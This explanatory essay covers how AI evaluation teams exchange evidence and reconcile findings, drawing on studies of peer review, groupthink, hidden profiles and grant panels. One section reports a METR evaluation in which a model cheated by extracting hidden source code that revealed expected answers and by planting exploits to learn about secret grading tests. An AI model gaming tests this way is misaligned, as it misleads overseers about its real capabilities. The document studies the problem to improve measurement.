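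*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether reviewers stick too closely to their own first scores. In the experiment, 108 researchers, mostly PhD students in computer science, reviewed a fake paper about a tool that flags untrustworthy products. Half saw an animated chart in which the tool raised a rating from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other half saw the chart frozen on its first frame, where the rating only reached 2.23. After this second group submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, showed them the working chart and let them revise their scores.

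The trick with the fault was clever, because reviewers had no reason to punish the paper for an error that its supposed authors hadn't made. Without anchoring, the revised scores should match those of the reviewers who saw the working chart from the start:

| | Frozen chart, first score | Same reviewers, revised score | Working chart from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |
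| Overall score (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |

After the revision, the frozen-chart group's evaluation scores matched those of the working-chart group, and its overall scores made up about three quarters of the gap. Liu and colleagues found no significant anchoring in either score, a result that is fairly convincing for the evaluation score but much weaker for the overall score. The chance that a random reviewer from the working-chart group gave a higher overall score than one from the frozen-chart group, with ties split evenly, was 59% before the revision and 50% after it. But the confidence interval for the second figure runs from 40% to 61%, which includes the original 59%. The 13 least confident reviewers in the frozen-chart group ended up with lower scores than their counterparts, which might be a sign of anchoring or just chance in a small sample.

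The trial also concerns a person's own earlier score, not somebody else's. It suggests that an evaluation team that has already written down its finding can still change it when it learns of a clear technical fault. It is less informative about disputes where the new evidence is open to argument.

Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested whether the first person to speak sways a group. At ICML 2020, a large machine learning conference, they chose 1,544 seemingly borderline papers whose reviewers disagreed. For a random half, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the most negative one to join in. For the other half, they reversed the order.

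Many reviewers did as they were asked, so those who opened discussions had given an average score of 4.03 out of 6 in the positive-opener group and 2.76 in the negative-opener group. The conference accepted 21% of papers with a positive opener and 25% of those with a negative one. Herding, in which the first speaker sways the others, would have raised the positive group's rate relative to the negative group's. The difference was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval runs from 8 points lower for the positive group to 1 point higher. Even allowing for the reviewers who ignored the request, any herding effect was probably no more than a few percentage points.

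This is a strong null result, but for a narrow question. Every reviewer had written a review and could read everyone else's before the discussion started, so the opening speaker had little left to reveal. Some older experiments did find that the first proposal predicted a group's decision better than its members' initial opinions did. In two of these, though, people chose when to speak, so the most forceful members may have spoken first and also dominated the rest of the discussion.

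Reviewers do influence each other, though. In the ICML trial, their scores moved closer together by about the same amount regardless of who spoke first. In a 2019 experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues cite, 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from other reviewers, not knowing that those reviewers were fictitious. This shows that a score alone can change an expert's answer. Moving towards a colleague's score isn't necessarily a mistake, since a real colleague might have noticed something the reviewer missed.

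Convergence after discussion doesn't show that the answer got better. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a study by Hofer and colleagues (2000) in which pairs of reviewers discussed the quality of medical care. Discussion increased agreement within pairs but not between them. If the discussions had led each pair towards the truth, the pairs should also have moved towards one another. Evaluators could use the same check if there were enough teams to form two groups that didn't communicate with each other.

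### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis developed the theory of groupthink in the early 1970s to explain how able advisers make terrible decisions. According to Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Janis first compared four American policy failures with two successes. The failures were the lack of preparation at Pearl Harbor, the advance into North Korea, the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation in Vietnam. The successes were the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He later added the Watergate cover-up to the failures.

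Janis thought the most important cause of groupthink was cohesion, meaning members' attachment to the group. The other causes he named were isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a preferred answer, and the lack of a methodical way to reach decisions. He described eight symptoms, including self-censorship, pressure on dissenters, an illusion that everyone agrees, and "mindguards" who shield the group from unwelcome information. A group with groupthink considers too few options and plays down the risks of the one it prefers.

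Groupthink is easy to recognise, which probably explains much of the theory's popularity. But Janis built it from cases whose outcomes he already knew. According to a critic writing in The Psychologist, he regarded experiments as rather sterile and artificial. Accounts written after a disaster also tend to dwell on ignored warnings, while similar warnings before a success may never be recorded.

Later, stricter case studies supported parts of Janis's theory of groupthink. In 1992, Tetlock and colleagues systematically compared accounts of ten decisions with descriptions of typical groupthink. They agreed with Janis's classification of his original seven cases. They found a strong link between faulty procedures and the urge to agree, but little or no link between group cohesion and that urge.

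Esser's review of 11 laboratory studies also found little support for the role of cohesion. In several of the studies, cohesive groups censored themselves less than other groups, perhaps because people find it easier to disagree with friends. A 1994 meta-analysis of nine studies found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions, although cohesion based on members liking each other might do harm in large groups.

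Leadership had a more consistent effect. In experiments by Flowers and by Leana, groups with directive leaders came up with fewer solutions. When the leader in Leana's study announced a preferred solution early, the group tended to accept it, even though members agreed with it less in private. But one study found that groups considered more alternatives when their leader promoted a solution. Some evidence also suggested that poor procedures lead to less disagreement and worse decisions, and that people decide more carefully when they expect to be held accountable for the result.

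The evidence is also limited because the studies used different tasks and measures, many of the groups had no shared history, and no experiment tested the whole theory. Esser concluded that it was too early to judge whether the theory was valid. More than a decade later, Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, still found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables, with mixed results.

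For evaluation teams, this makes friendship between the teams less of a concern than how they run joint meetings. Evaluators who share an office or have met weekly for months may be quite willing to criticise each other. Opening a meeting with the developer's or lead institute's verdict and then asking whether anyone objects is riskier. Leana's result suggests that some people would go along with the verdict while privately disagreeing. A private written judgement from each team would reveal that disagreement.

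Collecting judgements privately would not help if people had already persuaded themselves that the group was right. McCauley reanalysed Janis's cases and concluded that members came to believe in the group's choice in four of six groupthink decisions and merely complied in the other two. The researcher 't Hart described "anticipatory compliance" in the Iran–Contra affair, when officials did what they thought President Reagan wanted. Evaluators who depend on a developer for their next contract could do the same without speaking to each other, so several separate teams might soften their findings in the same direction.

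## When does exchanging evidence before reporting make the findings better?

Exchanging evidence before reporting can greatly improve the findings, especially when each team has evidence that the others lack and the right conclusion depends on all of it. The risks of hearing from another team early come mostly from learning its verdict.

Suppose three teams test whether a model can steal data from a company's network, and each starts with even odds that the model has crossed the threshold. All three know that the model failed a public test of the whole attack, which favours "no crossing" by a factor of 8. Only team A saw the model find an unknown software flaw, only team B saw it take over an administrator's account, and only team C saw it copy files out without setting off an alarm. These three observations have independent errors, and each favours a crossing by a factor of 4.

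Working alone, each team gets odds of 1/8 × 4 = 0.5, a probability of 33%, and reports that the model probably hasn't crossed the threshold. With all three teams' evidence, the odds are 1/8 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 8, a probability of 89%. Somebody has to see all of that evidence to reach 89%, because a vote among the teams would be unanimous for the less likely answer, and averaging their probabilities would give 33% again.

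### Hidden profiles

Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile. In an experiment by Stasser and Titus (1985), groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best given all the facts. When every member read all the facts, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When each member read only some of that candidate's good points, 18% did, although each group collectively had all the facts and could discuss them.

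Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies. Groups with hidden profiles were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups made better decisions when they brought up more of the facts that only one member knew, but they spent most of their time on facts that everyone knew.

Facts that everyone knows come up more often in discussion, partly because more people can mention them. Suppose each of three people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact all three know has a 1 − 0.7³ = 66% chance of coming up, while a fact only one knows has a 30% chance. Repeating the shared facts makes this imbalance worse. Van Swol, Savadori and Sniezek (2003) found that groups were more likely to switch from an inferior option to a better one when members didn't repeat shared information.

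People also often enter a discussion already favoring one conclusion. *Quality of group decisions by board members*, which draws on the same meta-analysis, attributes the failures partly to confirmation bias, because groups tend to stick with whatever most members preferred beforehand. In the network example, all three teams would start out believing that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, so each might treat its own worrying observation as an oddity not worth mentioning.

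Appointing someone to argue against the favoured option may help. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports an experiment in which groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but had more personal conflict. Groups need this help most when the hidden profile is strong, but the benefit may be smaller in those cases.

Unlike these students, evaluation teams can share complete run records instead of relying on what someone remembers to say in a meeting. But a team that receives thousands of transcripts still has to choose which to read, and will probably start with the tasks it already considers important. It's also unclear how often evaluators face a true hidden profile. The joint US–UK test of OpenAI's o1 came fairly close, since the model's unusual strength in cryptography showed up only in the US institute's tasks, and the UK institute could not have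 learned about it from its own published results.

### Why rational teams should end up agreeing

We should expect teams to agree more after they exchange what they know. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people cannot knowingly go on disagreeing if they have the same prior (the probabilities they would give before seeing any evidence) and both update it by Bayes' rule. Their current opinions must also be common knowledge, which means that each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows this, and so on. The result holds even if they have seen different evidence and don't show it to each other.

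For example, suppose two teams each start with a 20% probability that a model has crossed a threshold. Each runs a separate test that gives a positive result 80% of the time if the model has crossed the threshold and 10% of the time if it hasn't. Team A gets a positive result and estimates 67%, while team B gets a negative result and estimates 5%. When they exchange estimates, each can infer the other's test result because it knows the other's prior and the quality of its test. Both teams then calculate odds of 0.25 × 8 × 2/9 ≈ 0.44, or a probability of 31%.

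A rational team would have dropped from 67% to 31%, just as team A did. Agreement after an exchange therefore isn't a sign of bias, though an observer might suspect that team A had given in to pressure.

Agreement between teams doesn't show that they have pooled their evidence. Suppose two people each look at one of two tossed coins, and each says how likely it is that the coins match. Both say 50%, so they agree immediately, although together they have enough information to be certain. They can find the answer only by telling each other what they saw, because exchanging probabilities gives them no new information.

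Real teams often don't meet Aumann's assumptions. If team B had started at 50% instead of 20%, the same two test results would take it to 64% while team A stayed at 31%, and neither would have made a mistake. Teams may also mean different things by "crossed the threshold", in which case more evidence won't resolve their disagreement. Teams can therefore reasonably disagree even after sharing all their evidence, and a reader would want to know about the disagreement.

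### Exchanges that made answers more accurate

Experimenters need questions with known answers to test whether an exchange brings people closer to the truth. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) asked groups of people online to estimate quantities, showed each person the average answer of the people they were connected to, and let them revise. When everyone had the same number of connections, the group's average moved towards the truth.

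The average improved after people exchanged answers because the more accurate people tended to revise less. Suppose the truth is 10 and two people say 9 and 3, so their average is 6. If the first moves a tenth of the way towards the other's answer and the second moves halfway, their answers become 8.4 and 6, and the average rises to 7.2. If both had moved by the same fraction, the average would have stayed at 6.

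The shape of the network mattered a lot. When one person was connected to everyone else, the group moved towards that person's answer, which helped only if the correct answer lay in the same direction. In AI evaluation, the developer would naturally be at the centre of the network. Lorenz and colleagues' experiment showed that equal connections don't guarantee a gain either.

The mechanism might work for evaluation teams, since a team that has checked a success and can reproduce it has good reason to stand by its finding. But a team may also stand by its finding because it has told its funder what to expect, whether or not the finding is accurate.

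People in those groups saw only numbers, whereas Navajas and colleagues (2018) studied face-to-face discussion. They asked an audience of more than 5,000 people in Buenos Aires eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed four of the questions in groups of five and tried to agree on an answer. The average of the answers agreed on by just four groups, or 20 people, was more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers.

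The groups in Buenos Aires didn't confer with one another, which probably matters as much as the discussion within each group. If a persuasive member misleads one group, the other groups can still offset the mistake. In a single discussion among all 20 people, the same member could have misled everyone.

The best evidence on difficult judgements comes from a two-year tournament in forecasting world events, in which Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams that could share information and argue online. Team members still gave their own probabilities, and these were more accurate than those of people working alone. Forecasting is more like evaluation than guessing the height of a tower is, because forecasters have to search for evidence and weigh it. But the forecasters regularly found out what had happened and could learn whose arguments to trust.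 An evaluation team that says a model can't help build a weapon may never find out whether it was right.

### Several groups, the same material

When nobody knows the right answer, a partial substitute is to give the same material to several groups that don't communicate. Each member's conclusion can be written as a sum:

conclusion = truth + error common to all groups + error of this group + this member's own error

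If the members of a group talk until they agree, their own errors almost disappear from view, and the group looks reliable to everyone in the room. But the group's error may have grown in the meantime, for instance because a confident member moved everyone in the same direction. That error becomes visible only when someone compares the group with another one. (Neither comparison reveals an error common to all groups, so a discussion that removed one would get no credit for it.)

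Hofer and colleagues measured this in their study, which found that discussion increased agreement only within pairs of reviewers. Thirteen doctors reviewed the hospital records of 95 patients who had suffered harm such as kidney failure or dangerously low potassium. They rated whether medical care had caused the problem and how good the care had been. They then discussed their differences in pairs, cleared up factual discrepancies and rated each record again. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

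| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Did care cause the problem? Agreement within pairs | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Did care cause the problem? Agreement between pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Quality of care: agreement within pairs | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Quality of care: agreement between pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Agreement between pairs rose slightly, but averaging alone can produce a rise like that. If agreement is w within pairs and b between pairs, and all ratings vary equally, the correlation between two pairs' average ratings is 2b/(1 + w). This gives 0.49 before the discussion and 0.47 after it for the question about cause, and 0.21 and 0.22 for quality of care. Averaging each pair's separate ratings without any meetings would have given about equally consistent results.

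Before discussing a record, the partners also agreed with each other more than with other doctors, which suggests that they had gradually learned each other's standards. Evaluators who meet every week, as the institutes in the 2024 pilot did, could do the same, and might then agree even on a test they hadn't discussed.

These doctors all read the same records, so nobody had private evidence to contribute. Talking could correct only oversights and differences in interpretation. The result is a reason for caution when teams interpret shared data together, but it is much weaker evidence about teams that each ran their own tests.

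### Grant panels

Panels that award research grants also discuss the same material. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that reviewed the same 65 medical research proposals in Finland. The reviewers agreed only weakly, with a reliability of about 0.23 according to *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, and discussion didn't improve their agreement.

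Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, split 42 experienced reviewers into four panels and filmed the meetings. The panels drew on the same 25 cancer research applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), though not every panel received all 25. In each panel, three reviewers scored each application from 1 (best) to 9 before the meeting, and the panel discussed only the half with the best scores. After each discussion, the three reviewers announced new scores and the other members added theirs.

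One application received average first scores of 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3 from the reviewers in three of the panels. After discussion, those panels scored it 2.0, 2.9 and 5.0. Pier and colleagues measured agreement across all applications with a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and less than 0 for anything worse:

| | Reviewers' first scores | Reviewers' final scores | Whole panel's final scores |
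|---|---|---|---|
| Within panels | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Between panels, all applications | 0.23 | – | – |
| Between panels, discussed applications only | −0.01 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

Agreement within panels rose sharply, to 0.67, although that figure partly reflects a rule that other members should score within the range of the three reviewers' scores unless they announced otherwise. For the applications that were discussed, agreement between panels was close to zero both before and after discussion. Pier and colleagues concluded that it fell from 0.23 to −0.05, but that comparison is misleading because only the discussed applications have final scores.

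The gap between the highest and lowest panel averages also grew, from 0.7 to 1.3 points, which they took as a further sign of divergence. But panels discussed only applications with good first scores, which would have kept the first averages close together. The change was also only borderline significant (p = 0.051) and based on 12 applications. The study provides good evidence that discussion didn't bring the panels' scores closer together, but much weaker evidence that it moved them further apart.

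The films suggest why the panels settled on different scores. In one meeting, three reviewers each announced a final score of 4. The chair then said that the concerns they had raised were serious and that 4 was a very good score. All three changed to 5, one after another. The chair had added no facts about the application and had changed only their sense of what a 4 meant. Another panel gave the same application a 3.

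Reviewers also changed their scores more often in panels where members challenged one another's scores more. The correlation was 0.98, but it is only suggestive because it comes from eight data points.

Evaluators could have the same trouble with a threshold defined by a phrase like "meaningful help to an attacker". Through discussion, a group might settle on an interpretation of "meaningful" that no other group would recognise. Explaining the scale before scoring starts may work better than negotiating it during the meeting. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, showed public health professors a short training video about the NIH scale. Those who watched it chose the correct rating for a description more often than those who hadn't, and they agreed more with each other. Every panel could watch the same video, so it could reduce differences between panels as well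 as within them.

A meeting can't add much consistency when reviewers already agree closely. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports that experts who judged proposals for a large European research programme agreed closely before their meetings, and that their separate scores were close to the consensus they reached afterwards. The paper suggests that the high quality of the proposals may explain some of the agreement.

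Reviewers' own impressions are a poor guide to whether a discussion improved the decision. In *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues (2020) surveyed reviewers, who mostly liked panel discussions and thought they clarified differing opinions. But in some earlier studies the paper cites, discussion changed the funding outcome for only 10% to 13% of proposals.

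### 164 teams and one set of market data

Grant reviewers give opinions, whereas evaluation teams produce measurements. A closer parallel is an experiment in finance by Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Nonstandard Errors*. They gave 164 research teams the same 720 million records of trades in a European stock index future. Each team estimated the yearly percentage change in six features of the market, such as its efficiency and the share of trading done for clients. The work took place in 2021 in four stages:

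| Stage | What the teams received | What they submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The data, and instructions to work in complete secrecy | Estimates, a short paper and code |
| 2 | Written comments from two anonymous evaluators | A revised version |
| 3 | The five highest-rated papers, without their authors' names | A revised version |
| 4 | Nothing new | Final estimates, with no need for code to support them |

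The estimates moved much closer together. Averaged over the six questions, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles shrank by 47%, from 7.2 to 3.8 percentage points, and the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles shrank by 68%, from 56.3 to 17.9 points. The changes at most individual steps were not statistically significant, so we can't tell whether the comments or the example papers did more. Because every team received both, we also don't know how much the teams would have converged if they had only rechecked their own work.

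Menkveld and colleagues can't say whether the estimates became more accurate, because they had no correct answers to compare them with. They think there is "no right path in an absolute sense" through such an analysis. Still, some of the spread in the first stage was surely error. One team reported that market efficiency had changed by 74,491% a year, and some teams did not realise that the organisers wanted yearly figures. The first estimates also varied less among papers that the evaluators rated highly, and among teams whose code reproduced their results. Feedback therefore probably removed some bad work.

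But the median estimate hardly moved between the first stage and the last, so a reader who took the median of all 164 teams would have learned about the same thing from either stage. The gain went to readers who would have relied on a single team. Readers of AI evaluations usually have reports from one team, or two or three at most, so removing wild errors would help them more than it would help someone with 164 reports.

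Convergence can also hide a useful disagreement. Teams that measured market efficiency by comparing price movements over seconds and minutes tended to find a decline, while some that used days, weeks or months found an improvement. If everyone had copied a top-rated paper that used minutes, the reports would have agreed on a decline, and readers wouldn't have learned that the answer depends on the time scale. If the institutes in the 2024 pilot had all used one prompt for the reading test, they would have hidden a disagreement in the same way.

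An exchange can correct a team's confidence even if it changes no estimates. Menkveld and colleagues offered some teams $300 for a good prediction of how widely the first estimates would vary. On average, the predictions were 72% too low. A team that works alone can easily assume that other competent teams would get roughly the same answer, and may then state its finding too confidently.

### What has to be true for the gains to be real

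The studies in which exchange improved accuracy, and those in which it only increased agreement, differ in several ways that matter for AI evaluation:

| Condition | Why it helps | Does it hold for AI evaluation teams? |
|---|---|---|
| The teams hold different evidence | An exchange gives each team facts it couldn't get alone | Partly. Many run their own private tasks, but they also share benchmarks and information from the developer |
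| Someone can demonstrate who is right | Teams change their minds because of a proof, not because of status or numbers | For broken tasks, software faults and confirmed successes, but not usually for verdicts on a threshold |
| No single team dominates the exchange | One team's mistake doesn't spread to all the others | Often not, because the developer has the first results and the most information |
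| Other groups stay outside the exchange | Comparing groups reveals errors that a group has talked itself into | Rarely. Joint exercises have usually put all the teams in one group |
| The teams later learn the right answer | They find out whose arguments to trust | Rarely, except on test models whose abilities someone already knows |

The most important factor is probably whether anyone can demonstrate the answer. *Group deliberation*, a set of course notes, distinguishes tasks where an explanation can convince people of the correct solution from judgement tasks, where no such proof exists. The parsing fault in the 2024 pilot was the first kind, because the logs were enough to settle it and nobody had to defer to anyone. Whether a model's help to an attacker is "meaningful" is a judgement, so the results from the doctors and the grant panels are a better guide there than the pilot.

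If one team reports that a model broke into a practice network, another team can rerun the attack and check for leaked answers, so exchanging evidence early will probably make both teams' findings more accurate. The second team still has to search for a successful attack itself if the first reports that the model failed to break in, because the first team's records can't rule out that a better attempt would have worked.

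## Can cross-examination settle differences between teams?

Two teams can exchange all their evidence and still report different findings. In reconciliation, they trace why their findings differ and decide which differences to remove. This works well when the cause is a fault that someone can find and fix. Otherwise, cross-examination rarely produces agreement, but it can establish exactly what the teams disagree about, which is often more useful to readers than an agreed figure.

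### How to trace a difference

Teams should first state their disagreement in measurable terms. A dispute about whether a model is "dangerous at hacking" is much harder to investigate than one in which team A reports that the model solved 60% of 100 hacking tasks and team B reports that it solved 40%.

The teams then exchange their code, settings and full transcripts, and swap one component at a time. For instance, team B might use team A's harness but keep everything else the same. Rescoring saved transcripts with the other team's scoring rule costs almost nothing, so it makes sense to do that before paying for new runs.

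Swapping can mislead the teams if the components interact. Suppose that team A combined its own harness with a large token budget, team B combined its own harness with a small one, and the four possible combinations give these success rates:

| | Small token budget | Large token budget |
|---|---|---|
| Team B's harness | 40% | 43% |
| Team A's harness | 42% | 60% |

Team A's large budget helps only when the harness can make use of it, perhaps by letting the model keep notes during a long attempt. Both teams have to try swapping components to discover this. Team B, starting from 40%, gains 2 points with A's harness and 3 with A's budget, so it might conclude that neither matters much. Team A, starting from 60%, loses 17 points with B's harness and 18 with B's budget, so it might conclude that either one explains nearly the whole gap. Testing every combination of five components would take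 2⁵ = 32 sets of runs, so in practice the teams will have to choose the components that seem most likely to explain the gap.

A change of answer format may have altered one comparison between OpenAI's models o3 and o1. According to Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, OpenAI reported that both models scored 59% on SecureBio's multiple-choice test of troubleshooting in virology labs. SecureBio later asked the models to pick out every correct answer instead of just one, which is much harder, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden a real improvement. But OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain everything. Settling this would require giving both models the same questions in both formats.

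Once the teams know where their methods differ, each should question the other's reasoning. They can ask why the other team threw out certain runs, or what result would change its mind. It helps if each team first summarises the other's case until the other team accepts the summary, because some disputes turn out to be misunderstandings.

The teams should record their original figures and every change, along with the reason for it and who suggested it. Without the original figures, readers can't tell whether the teams agreed before cross-examination or only after it.

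Reed and colleagues used a similar process to compare developers' safety reports with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. For most of the tests, two analysts separately judged whether the report met each criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three authors then discussed the disagreements and resolved them by consensus or, in a few cases, by majority vote. They invited the developers to object before finalising the results. One of STREAM's criteria is that developers describe any notable disagreements about what their results mean.

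### Which differences to remove

The right response depends on why the findings differ:

| Kind of difference | Example | What the teams should do |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | One team's parser misses correct answers | Remove it, rerun the test, and report the old and new figures |
| Sampling noise | Each team drew its own 100 tasks, and one happened to draw easier ones | Pool the results or run more tasks, and report the remaining uncertainty |
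| Legitimate choice of method | The teams used different prompts or token budgets | Report both results and the conditions that produced them |
| Different definition | One team counts a break-in as a success only if nobody detects it | Report two quantities under two names |
| Different standard of proof | One team reports a crossing when it is 50% sure, the other only at 90% | Report the probability, and let whoever makes the decision set the standard |

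When teams cross-examine each other's findings, they should remove only the errors caused by bugs. The institutes in the 2024 pilot roughly followed this rule when they fixed the parsing fault on the maths test but left the nine-point spread on the reading test unchanged.

Whether a gap could be noise depends on whether the teams used the same tasks. Suppose team A measures a 55% success rate and team B 45%, each on its own random sample of 100 tasks. The standard error of the difference is the square root of 0.25/100 + 0.25/100, or about 7 points, so a 10-point gap could easily be chance. But if both teams used the same 100 tasks, they can compare results task by task. Suppose their results differed on only 12 tasks, and the model succeeded for team A on 11 of those. If each of those 12 was equally likely to favor either team, a split at least that lopsided in either direction would happen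 about 0.6% of the time, so the teams should look for another cause.

Teams that agree on the evidence can still reach different verdicts if they have different standards of proof. If both think there is a 70% probability that a model has crossed a threshold, the team that requires 50% will report a crossing and the team that requires 90% won't. More testing might move them both above 90%, but arguing about the existing evidence won't resolve the difference. The right standard depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. If p is the probability of a crossing, M is the harm from missing one and F is the harm from a false alarm, extra safeguards are worth having when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p > F/(F + M). If a missed crossing would be nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the safeguards are worth having at any probability above 10%. A regulator or developer has to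 judge those harms, and evaluators shouldn't do it for them by compromising on a standard.

Teams under pressure to agree may be tempted to call a legitimate choice a bug, because everyone accepts that bugs should be fixed. They can check for this by asking whether they would make the same correction if it moved their results further apart.

### One model, three time horizons

A single evaluation in June 2026 shows how much a definition can matter. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than for any public model it had evaluated on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests that would mark its work. METR calculated the model's time horizon, at 50% reliability, in three ways:

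| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. If three teams had each published one of these figures, they would have seemed to disagree sharply about the model, even though they could have been looking at the same transcripts.

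Averaging the three figures would hide the reason they differ. The mean of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours is about 117 hours, and the geometric mean, which suits quantities that differ by multiples, is about 60. Neither average measures anything a developer or regulator would want to know. The lowest of the original figures describes what the model achieves within the rules, and the highest describes how often it can get a passing mark by any means. The middle figure leaves out the cheating, which left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks and is why the interval is so wide.

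Suppose someone wants to know what the model could do without cheating. Counting the runs where it cheated as failures gives too low a figure if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes gives too high a figure if it couldn't have solved them all. The teams can't settle this by arguing over the transcripts, which show only what the model did. They could learn more by closing the leaks, rewording the instructions and rerunning the tasks. This might work, since METR thinks that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat. If the question is instead whether the model has reached a hacking threshold, a successful exploit against the test environment could itself be evidence of the dangerous skill.

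METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. Teams that preferred different time horizons could therefore have agreed on that conclusion. A team that wanted to cross-examine METR would do better to ask about those other scores than about the time horizon.

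An outside team can question only the evidence it is allowed to see, so it might not get a full answer. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says that the review did not lead it to change any conclusions, and that it understood the review to be about confidentiality.

### The danger of checking only the odd result

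When two teams agree and a third doesn't, the two may have made the same mistake. Suppose a model's true score on 100 questions is 95. Two teams use the same faulty parser, which misses five correct answers, so both report 90. The third team uses a sound parser and reports 95. If only the third team re-examines its work, which seems natural because its score is the outlier, the group may well end up agreeing on 90.

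This can happen even if the third team corrects only real mistakes. Suppose its software wrongly accepted two answers and wrongly rejected two others, so the errors cancelled out. Because the team is looking for reasons why its score is too high, it finds the two wrongly accepted answers, and its score drops to 93. Nobody looks for the wrongly rejected ones. The team might then stop searching because 93 is close enough to 90, or adopt the other teams' parser to avoid more work.

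In the 2024 pilot, Singapore's result on the maths test differed from the other two and was wrong, so the institutes found the fault by checking it. But if two of the three institutes had used Singapore's original set-up, the odd result would have been the correct one.

The remedy is to check the results that agree as closely as the one that doesn't. This needn't take much work. In the example, each of the first two teams has ten answers marked wrong, five of which are actually right. Someone who reads four of those ten at random has a 98% chance of seeing at least one that the parser missed, compared with about 19% if the four are drawn from all 100 answers. To catch faults that raise a score, such as leaked answers, someone also has to read a sample of the answers marked right.

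The checks work better still if the people doing them don't know which team's transcripts they are reading or which score differs from the others. They then have no reason to stop when the scores match. None of this helps if all three teams use the faulty parser and nobody checks results that agree. Teams should therefore examine some transcripts even when their scores agree.

### Adversarial collaboration

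Scientists sometimes settle disputes by designing an experiment with their opponents. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, called this adversarial collaboration. Their dispute was about Linda, a fictional woman who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about discrimination. In earlier studies, most people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

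Daniel Kahneman thought people made this mistake because Linda resembles a typical feminist. Ralph Hertwig thought the mistake disappeared when researchers asked how many of 100 people like Linda would fit each description. He suggested it had persisted in some of these studies because "and" is ambiguous. For example, if someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, the guests needn't be both. Hertwig proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" and predicted that it would eliminate the mistake. Kahneman accepted this wording as a fair test but predicted that people would still make the mistake.

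Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. Different students answered each version, so nobody saw the contradiction directly. The average answers for Linda were:

| Experiment | Bank tellers | Both, joined by "and" | Both, joined by "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one unrelated occupation also on the page | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2: nothing else on the page | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
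| 3: five other descriptions on the page | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first experiment supported Kahneman on Linda, although a similar story about a man named James produced no effect. Hertwig then proposed removing the unrelated item, Kahneman proposed adding several items, and both men's predictions came true. None of the three had expected the other items on the page to matter so much.

Hertwig and Kahneman accepted that the extra items made people compare the options, but still disagreed about how this changed their answers. Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman conceded that the effect could vanish under conditions he hadn't foreseen. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar et al., 2021) reports a larger replication with 1,032 participants. It again found the effect for Linda but not for James,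 and found no support for the idea that ambiguity explains the effect. FORRT, which catalogues replications, records the overall outcome as mixed.

The collaboration uncovered a condition that determined which side's prediction came true, though it didn't produce agreement. Evaluation teams could hope for a similar result, such as learning that one team's prompt works only with a particular harness.

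Mellers and colleagues drew up a protocol from their experience, and several of its rules would suit evaluation teams:

- Each side says in advance which results would change its mind, and the arbiter writes this down.
- Everyone accepts that the first experiment will probably be inconclusive, and each side may then propose one more.
- The arbiter controls the data and can publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate.
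- The final paper has a joint account of the results and separate discussions of whatever remains in dispute.

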